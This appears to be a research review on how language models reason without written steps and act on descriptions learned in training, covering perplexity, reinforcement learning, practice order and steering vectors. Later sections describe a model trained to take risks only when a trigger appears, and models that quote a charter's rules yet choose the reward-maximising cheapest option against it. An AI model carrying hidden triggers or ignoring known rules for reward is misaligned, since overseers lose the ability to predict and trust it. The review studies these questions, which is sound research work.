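Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of draganover's December 2026 analysis of perplexity, reports that the check on open-weight models covered 25 of them. It also reports that an internal OpenAI model could do, without visible reasoning, tasks that take people about 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50. These details deserve some caution. The 25-minute figure is far above Redwood Research's estimate of three minutes for GPT-5.5, but differences between the tasks could explain part of the gap.

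Barlark also reports that the analysis excluded Claude models that reasoned in more than 10 per cent of their samples when they should have answered at once, and counted individual samples with reasoning as wrong. These rules could hide a benefit of reinforcement learning, because the models with the most reasoning training may be the most likely to reason before answering.

A strong correlation with perplexity shows that pretraining matters, but it cannot show that reinforcement learning doesn't. Suppose three base models have silent scores of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and that their log-perplexities fall in equal steps. Reinforcement learning then adds 10 points to each, giving 20, 30 and 40. The scores line up perfectly with perplexity both before and after, so the correlation gives no hint of the 10 points. A simple model makes the missing information explicit:

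$$S = a - b \log(\text{perplexity}) + c\,R$$

Here $S$ is the silent score after post-training and $R$ is the amount of reinforcement learning. To estimate $c$, researchers need models with similar perplexity but different amounts of reinforcement learning, or the same model before and after it. If developers give their better base models more reinforcement learning, some of the effect of reinforcement learning could appear to come from perplexity.

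Ivanov did this kind of analysis for general capability in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026). He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using their release dates and their base models' log-perplexity to predict their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises performance on many benchmarks. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved.

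Something other than perplexity therefore made these models better, and post-training is an obvious candidate. But release date is a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, and the index does not measure answers without written reasoning. Repeating the analysis with a no-CoT score in place of the index would be much more useful. If later models did no better on that score at a given perplexity, it would be hard to argue that reinforcement learning has a large effect on silent reasoning.

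### Looped models

Architecture can change no-CoT ability without any change in post-training. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) repeats a press report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth". draganover describes GPT-6 Astra as reportedly a looped transformer, which runs its activations through some of the same layers more than once before it produces a token.

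Looping let the eight-layer network use unpractised second facts. It would allow more lookups per token and let layers that hold a needed fact supply it on a second pass. According to Barlark's summary, GPT-6 Astra is about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend of earlier models on one benchmark when Astra is left out of the fit. OpenAI included Astra in its own fit, which made the model appear to follow the trend. Astra presumably differs from its predecessors in other ways too, including its post-training, so we cannot attribute the whole jump to looping.

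### Pretraining or reinforcement learning?

The evidence suggests that silent two-hop reasoning comes mainly from pretraining and architecture. The ability emerges during pretraining on SOCRATES, it did not appear in Karmim and colleagues' small models without the right pretraining exposure, and no-CoT ability in general follows base-model perplexity. The failures on invented facts also support this, since a real second fact helped more than hundreds of demonstrations.

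The case against reinforcement learning as a source of silent reasoning is much weaker than the case for pretraining, because none of these studies compares a model's composability before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could contribute in at least two ways. It can improve the recall of single facts, which raises two-hop accuracy even if composability stays the same. It might also make correct two-hop answers more common when the model already produces them occasionally. Ordinary RLVR is unlikely to have the second effect, since it mostly rewards answers that follow long written reasoning. The evidence above is compatible with reinforcement learning having a modest effect or none.

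The two sources are also becoming harder to separate because developers, including those of Olmo 3, put written reasoning from post-trained models into the later phases of pretraining. Reinforcement learning on one generation of models can then affect the next generation's base model. Even if a before-and-after comparison suggests that an improvement came from pretraining, it could partly come from earlier reinforcement learning.

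To measure the direct effect, researchers could take a model that answers some SOCRATES questions silently and train it with reinforcement learning, forbidding written reasoning and rewarding only correct answers. They would then compare the model before and after training on pairs of facts that it knew both times, scoring pairs whose second fact appeared in the training questions separately from the rest. If the account based on the eight-layer network carries over, composability should rise for the first group, but hardly at all for pairs whose second fact the model never had to use as a second step, in this training or in pretraining. A clear rise for those pairs too would be the first good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason from its stored knowledge without writing out the steps.

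## Acting on descriptions learned in training

A model trained on the sentence "Pangolin answers in German" may be able to repeat it and still reply in English when a user addresses the model as Pangolin. To pass a declarative generalization test, the model has to treat the sentence as an instruction and apply it to inputs that the sentence doesn't mention.

### Descriptions of fictional chatbots

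In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues first saw a model fail to act on descriptions from its training. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 base model on 300 copies of one description for each of seven invented chatbots, then asked it 100 questions per chatbot. The model performed the right task at most 6 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent before fine-tuning. They attribute the difference to noise in the automatic marking.

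Accuracy rose to 17 per cent when the training data included 300 paraphrases of each description, written by ChatGPT, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Paraphrasing a tenth of the training documents was enough to raise accuracy above the original model's. Examples of other chatbots at work did not help unless the training data also contained paraphrases.

When the prompt named only the company behind a chatbot, so that the model had to connect two documents, the best score was 9 per cent. This is an average over seven very different tasks, so a model could get the same score by succeeding 63 per cent of the time on one task and always failing the other six. The average obscures some real success, since with one prompt GPT-3 models answered most of the Pangolin questions in German.

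Memory was not the main obstacle. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions when asked in new wordings, but they improved less at acting on them. Larger models acted on them more often, partly because they were better at the tasks themselves, even with the description in the prompt. The two abilities can be separated by writing

$$A = P \times U$$

where $P$ is accuracy with the description in the prompt, $A$ is accuracy with the description only in the weights, and $U$ is the share of the ability that survives the move. Suppose post-training makes a model better at following instructions, so that $P$ rises from 0.60 to 0.90, and leaves $U$ at 0.40. $A$ rises from 0.24 to 0.36, although the model is no better at using what it has read.

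Berglund and colleagues used only base models, so acting on a description does not require post-training, at least when the task is familiar. GPT-3 could already write German and only had to learn from the description when to do so.

### Two orders of training

In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook and colleagues set a harder task, in which a model has to carry out a procedure that it has only read. One of their invented functions, Blaankle, doubles a number and removes any minus sign. The declarative loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{decl}}$, is the model's loss on the function's code, and the execution loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{exec}}$, is its loss on the correct output for a given input. A small training step on the code, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the execution loss by approximately

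$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{exec}} \approx -\eta\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{exec}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{decl}}$$

If the gradients of the recitation loss and the execution loss are perpendicular, learning to recite the code doesn't make the model better at running it. If their dot product is 5 and the learning rate is 0.01, the execution loss falls by about 0.05, which makes the correct output about 5 per cent more probable. This raises the question of whether other training can align the two gradients.

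Cook and colleagues divided the functions into a practice set, for which the model sees worked examples, and a test set, for which it only ever sees the code. They compared two orders of training:

| Order | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Practise, then read ("proactive") | Code and examples for the practice set | Code for the test set |
| Read, then practise ("retroactive") | Code for both sets | Examples for the practice set |

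Practising before reading the documents can change how the model learns from them, whereas practising afterwards can help with the test set only by making the model use documents it has already learned.

The researchers applied the design to four kinds of material:

| Material | What the model reads | Practice set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random arithmetic | Invented functions built from loops, conditions and arithmetic | 100 functions | 100 functions |
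| Leetcode | Solutions to real programming problems | 500 problems | 100 problems |
| Ciphers | Code for new variants of classic ciphers | The 500 Leetcode problems | 3 ciphers |
| Grammars | Rules for forming sentences in artificial languages | 100 grammars | 100 grammars |

Each practised item came with 30 examples. The prompts that introduced the code used 20 different templates, and this variation was essential, much as paraphrases were for Berglund and colleagues.

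Most of the experiments used instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. On random arithmetic, every model scored zero before training. After training first on applying functions and then on descriptions of functions, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 37 per cent on functions that its training data described but never showed in use. Either kind of training alone produced little or no improvement.

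Reading alone failed, so ordinary post-training had not taught these models to run a program they had only read. They had already been through instruction tuning, and Qwen3 models also learn to reason at length. Many instruction-tuning examples place an instruction in the prompt and reward the model for following it there. That should raise $P$, but it doesn't train the model to link its behaviour to documents in its weights.

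The order of the training data matters less when the descriptions are repeated many times. When Cook and colleagues mixed all the data into a single stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct approached the two-stage result as they added more copies of the test functions' code. They suggest that the early copies don't help because the model has not yet learned how code relates to outputs. A model could therefore learn to connect a description with behavior without any special order if its pretraining data repeats the description many times and includes examples of behavior that matches other descriptions.

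### With and without written reasoning

The models did best when they wrote out their reasoning, which let them compute a function one operation at a time. This way, they could also run a composite function, which applies one function to the output of another, after training on the code of the two parts separately. These successes belong to the mixed case, so they show that a model stored the code in a usable form but not that it can run the code without writing out the steps.

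Models were less accurate on random arithmetic when they answered immediately, though larger models kept some ability. Only GPT-4o could run composite functions this way. Each part already takes several operations, so a composite may need more steps than a smaller model can fit into a forward pass.

The grammar experiments involved no written reasoning in training or testing. Each grammar set rules such as the order of subject, verb and object and whether adjectives follow nouns, and a parser checked the model's sentences. After either stage alone, the models' sentences scored about as well as random strings of words. After both stages, the models did far better on grammars for which they had seen only the rules. Producing a sentence takes many forward passes, but none of the text is an intermediate step, so this is out-of-context reasoning by the strict definition. However, the grammars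 share a small set of features, so a model that has practised 100 of them has probably met every feature of a new grammar before, though not in the same combination.

Instructions in the prompt still worked better than instructions in the weights, so $U$ remained below 1 even after training designed to raise it. Code also worked better than an English description of the same function, although the difference was smaller in larger models. The English description of Blaankle is clear, but longer programs are harder to describe without ambiguity.

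The paper's subtitle claims that an instruction is worth 100 examples. On random arithmetic, Qwen3-14B learned a new function from its code at least about as well as from up to 100 examples. This held both when the model reasoned in writing, with examples that showed every step, and when it answered immediately, with examples that gave only inputs and outputs. But both versions of the model had first gone through the practice stage, which used 30 examples of each of 100 functions, or 3,000 in all. If learning a function from its code then saves 100 examples, it takes 30 new functions to save as many examples as the practice used.

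Code also helps when the available examples overrepresent some cases. Cipher examples on the web often shift each letter by 13 places, so a model trained on a similar mix does worse on less common shifts. GPT-4o performed more evenly across shifts after training on the cipher's code, and did best after training on both the code and the unbalanced examples.

### Practising questions before reading documents

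An earlier paper, *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), found that practice can also help a model learn plain facts from documents. The researchers trained Llama 2 on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about 2023, most of which covered events too recent for the model to know. They tested it on questions about 256 film articles and set aside another 1,720 articles, with questions about them, for practice.

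Training on the 256 new articles drove the 7-billion model's perplexity on them down to 1, so it could predict every token almost with certainty. It still answered only 27.6 per cent of the questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference:

| Training, in order | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| New articles | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| Practice and new articles, then practice questions | 30.3 | 46.4 |
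| Practice questions, then new articles | 28.6 | 49.7 |
| Practice questions and articles together, then new articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| Everything mixed together | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2 | 78.2 |

Training on articles first and questions afterwards, the usual order, raised the smaller model's score by only 2.7 points and the larger model's by 4.7. Training on questions and their articles before the new articles raised the scores by 17.8 and 21.0 points. The smaller model scored highest, at 48.1 per cent, when training began with questions alone and then combined them with their articles.

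Jiang and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Showing the model the new articles again during practice left the score at 30.2, so forgetting those articles does not explain why the usual order fails. Training on the practice articles without their questions gave a score of 26.9, so extra reading does not explain the gain either.

They also varied the order within the practice stage. When all three repetitions of a question came before the three repetitions of its article, the model later scored 38.2 on the new articles. When the questions came after the article, it scored 27.2, no better than with no practice. The difference was much smaller, 45.9 against 43.2, when the model cycled through all the material three times. This is unsurprising because, from the second cycle onwards, every article follows a question about it, whichever comes first within a cycle.

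The researchers think that the model first learns how people will ask for information and then stores new information accordingly. For example, the sentence "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" doesn't name the film *Oppenheimer*, but a model already trained on questions about who edited a film may learn to attach Lame's name to the film when it trains on the sentence. This would improve recall rather than reasoning. The improvement would occur when the model stores the fact, at an earlier stage than the recall improvements that reinforcement learning produced in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

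Some of the benefit is specific to the subject. The smaller model scored 36.9 on films after practice on other subjects and 45.4 after practice on films. But the usual order also did worse across subjects, at 23.6, so most of the advantage carried over. It also carried over to invented biographies, where earlier practice on Wikipedia raised accuracy from 29.6 to 58.1 per cent. The model scored 95.2 per cent with the biography in the prompt, so practice closed less than half of the gap.

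These results are from an older generation of models. Developers now often train on questions and instructions before post-training, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. A recent base model may already have had some of this practice, so the advantage over the usual order could be smaller. However, *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) still treats the usual order, training a base model on documents and then on questions, as the conventional baseline.

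### Other ways to make documents useful

Later researchers have looked for simpler ways to get the same benefit. In *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the right order and proportions are hard to choose when combining questions with documents. They treat a document as a set of training examples in which the preceding text is the input and the next token is the label. A question about the same fact has a different input but the same label, so answering it requires generalising to new inputs.

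Zhu and colleagues tested this idea by training a small Qwen2 model on 1,000 invented biographies. As the model got better at completing the documents, it also got better at answering questions it had not been trained on. Three paraphrases of each biography worked much better than one version. Because an automatic paraphrase can alter a fact, they also tried changing only the spacing and punctuation around the text, and report that this helped too. On this account, Berglund and colleagues needed paraphrases because a single wording is like a single training example.

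*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that adding related background material also substantially improved what a model learned from its documents, though it did not consistently beat paraphrases when the total amount of text was the same. Surrounding context helped more with facts, while prerequisite knowledge that the documents did not explain helped more with inferences. The prerequisite texts did not contain the answers to the inference questions any more often, so the model was probably using them to understand the documents.

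Another approach is to rewrite the training documents. *Knowledge-Instruct* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2025) turns a small collection of documents into instructions and answers and trains on those alone. *FineInstructions* (2026) does the same with pretraining text, using about 18 million instruction templates. Such methods can improve what a model learns, but they don't show much about whether it has become better at learning from ordinary documents, because the rewriting has already turned statements into the kind of text the model will have to produce.

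*Retrievable Gradients* (2026) instead explicitly trains the model to learn better from what it reads. The method takes a passage of up to 200 tokens, computes the training step that would make the passage more predictable, and tests whether that step helps the model answer later questions. It then adjusts the starting weights and the step size so that the step helps more. This trains the model to align the gradients of the reading and answering losses, which Cook and colleagues' practice stage does only indirectly.

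### Activating documents already learned

Cook and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked better than SFT for practising random arithmetic in the read-then-practise order, which is closer to ordinary model development. Under SFT, the model first memorised the practice examples and took longer to improve on the test functions. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO did considerably better than SFT, and GRPO did better than DPO.

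DPO learns from fixed pairs of good and bad answers. It outperformed SFT, which suggests that wrong answers are useful for this task, though Zhang and colleagues found that they mattered little for factual recall. GRPO also trains the model on new answers it generates during training. But the reinforcement learning experiments let the model write out its reasoning, so they do not show that reinforcement learning is better at getting a model to use its training documents without written reasoning.

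The evidence for silent use comes from the grammars. Models were trained on the rules of every grammar and then practised half of the grammars by SFT. They could produce valid sentences in the other half, though less reliably than when practice came before the rules. On Leetcode, training on the descriptions first added almost nothing to practice alone, perhaps because the models had already learned similar programs.

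Training on a description of a behaviour can also help a model learn that behaviour faster in later training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained a model on descriptions of invented chatbots, including Axolotl, which favours words that begin with a vowel. The researchers then fine-tuned this model and a control model in seven rounds on answers that became increasingly like Axolotl's. The model trained on the descriptions used vowel-initial words half of the time after four rounds, while the control model took seven rounds to reach that level.

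Berglund and colleagues found a larger effect with reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of a small LLaMA model on chatbot descriptions but left Pangolin out of one copy's data. Both copies then wrote film reviews as Pangolin and could earn a reward of up to 1 for a positive tone and a further 10 for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. After 500 steps, the copy trained on Pangolin's description answered in German 88 per cent of the time and earned an average reward of about 9.2. The other copy never learned to earn the bonus, and its average reward stayed below 1.

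The description led the model to give German replies often enough for training to reward them. After training, the model tended to answer in German under other chatbots' names too, so it had learned a general habit and no longer relied on what it had read about Pangolin.

### When practising some rules weakens others

The largest recent test of this order had a less encouraging result. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained base models with 12 to 110 billion parameters on invented documents, gave them a short course of ordinary instruction tuning, and then had them practise only some of the rules in the documents.

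One set of documents described "Python 4", a fictional programming language with eight unusual rules. The practice examples used four of the rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons, and avoided the other four, such as writing AND in capitals. The table gives the percentage of suitable test problems on which the models used the rules, after different amounts of practice:

| Model | Practised rules, no practice | Practised rules, 1,024 examples | Other rules, no practice | Other rules, 256 examples | Other rules, 1,024 examples |
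|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 16.0 | 82.6 | 47.7 | 25.2 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.7 | 87.7 | 59.6 | 59.2 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75.8 | 91.2 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 49.6 |

The models had learned the other four rules from the documents about Python 4, since versions not trained on those documents almost never used them. But training the models to use half the rules made them use the other half less often. In GLM-4.5-Air, for example, use of capitalised operators fell from 65 to 22 per cent.

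Cook and colleagues' practice set contained 100 functions, and learning one general link between code and behaviour is easier than memorising each function separately. With only four rules, a model can learn each one separately. Seeing about 900 Python 4 programs that never use the other rules may also teach the model that Python 4 programs don't use them. Cook and colleagues found that accuracy on unpractised functions generally rose with the number of functions in the training data, which fits this explanation, but neither group tested it directly.

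The starting scores also overstate how well the models acted on descriptions, because the Python 4 documents contained sample code. In a second setting, the documents set out a charter for assigning crews to trading voyages. Gemma 3 12B followed the charter in 65 per cent of difficult cases after training on documents that included worked examples, and in 37 per cent after training on documents that only described the rules. A model not trained on documents about the charter scored 22 per cent. Much of the improvement therefore came from the examples rather than the descriptions.

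Baines and colleagues also had models practise five of the charter's seven clauses, then tested them on the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed the unpractised clauses in 53 per cent of cases if it had read the charter and 19 per cent if it had not. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. Reading about a rule helped, but far less than practising it, since both models followed the practised clauses almost perfectly.

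Knowing the rules did not guarantee that a model would act on them. In another experiment, GLM-4.5-Air was trained on 8,192 cases in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When 164 of the training cases were replaced with ones that favoured the lowest price, the figure fell to 13 per cent. Both versions of the model did about equally well on a quiz about the charter.

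In this setting, the documents had less effect on behaviour after reinforcement learning than after SFT. A Gemma 4 model that had learned the charter was trained with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous cases, without written reasoning. It then followed the charter only 8 points more often than a model never trained on it, and both usually chose the cheapest crew. With written reasoning, the model often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

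This seems to contradict Cook and colleagues, but the rewards were different. A model can't earn a reward for running Blaankle without knowing what it does, whereas in the ambiguous cases it can earn full reward by comparing prices. Reinforcement learning is likely to get a model to act on a document only if the model needs the document to succeed and already uses it some of the time.

Ordinary instruction tuning may be enough to make a model act on some of the documents it was trained on. Gemma 4 31B used the Python 4 rules it had not practised in about 60 per cent of cases when it was trained on the documents and then instruction-tuned. The researchers also added the weight changes that the same documents had produced in the base model to the finished instruct model. That version rarely used the rules, although further SFT and reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised its use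 of the unpractised ones to about 20 per cent. The comparison suggests that instruction tuning works better after training on the documents than before it, but adding the weight changes could also have disrupted what the model had learned.

### Learning a rule from examples

Models can also do the reverse and infer a description from examples. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained models on the distances between real cities and a place called only "City 12345". The models could then name the city and answer other questions about it. In another task, models trained on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could describe the function in words.

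Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, found something similar with behaviour. A model trained to choose the riskier of two options could report that it was inclined to take risks, although no training example called an option risky. The effects can also extend well beyond the trained task. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, a model that had learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds then acted as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

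A very simple change in a model can produce such results, even though they look like sophisticated inference. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated several of these tasks on Gemma 3 12B, training only a small add-on to a single layer. They then examined what the add-on contributed at 40 points in two texts, a training example and an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The contribution lay along almost the same line in both texts.

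The fine-tuning had therefore learned something close to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity:

$$h' = h + v$$

Here $h$ is the activity at one layer and $v$ does not depend on the input. To check this, Wang and colleagues discarded the add-on and trained $v$ directly. On the risk, city and function tasks, this single vector worked at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning. For cities and functions, they added it only where the code name appeared. When they applied the logit lens to the vector for cautious behaviour, the top words included "cautious" and several non-English words for reduction.

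They propose that the model already has an internal representation of caution, or of Tokyo, and uses it for many purposes. Training produces a vector that activates this representation, and the model can then apply everything it has learned about Tokyo to City 12345.

The learned vectors had little in common with the difference between the model's activity for a real city and its activity for the city's code name, and training from different starting points gave different vectors, so many directions can apparently have the same effect.

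### Is steering a form of reasoning?

By the behavioural definition, a model that says which country City 12345 is in has reasoned out of context, because neither the distances nor the name Tokyo appears in its prompt or output. But if Wang and colleagues are right, training had already identified the city by searching for a vector that made the distances easy to predict. When the model answers, it only has to look up Tokyo's country, much as it would if the prompt had said "Tokyo".

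Post-training could therefore produce impressive generalisation without improving a model's ability to reason. Fine-tuning that pushes a model towards a familiar concept can change its answers on many subjects, and this may also explain the Pangolin results. After reinforcement learning, the copy that answered in German under every chatbot's name behaved like a model with a "German" vector added on every prompt, although Berglund and colleagues did not look for such a vector.

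In one of Betley and colleagues' tasks, a model learns to take risks only when a trigger appears in the prompt, and must then report that it has such a trigger. Gemma learned the behaviour, even with a fixed vector, but was worse than the original model at reporting the trigger. Reporting also failed after ordinary fine-tuning, so the experiment cannot show whether reporting a conditional rule requires something more complex than steering. All these results come from one model, so they do not show whether instruction tuning or reasoning training affects how easily steering works.

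Cook and colleagues' programs are harder to explain this way. A vector that activates an existing concept can make a model answer in German, but the model has no existing concept for an invented function with loops and conditions. A separate vector for each function's name might still encode the program, which the model would then run with the same mechanisms it uses for code in the prompt. In that case, practice would have taught the model to store code in a form those mechanisms can use, but the model would already have been able to run it.
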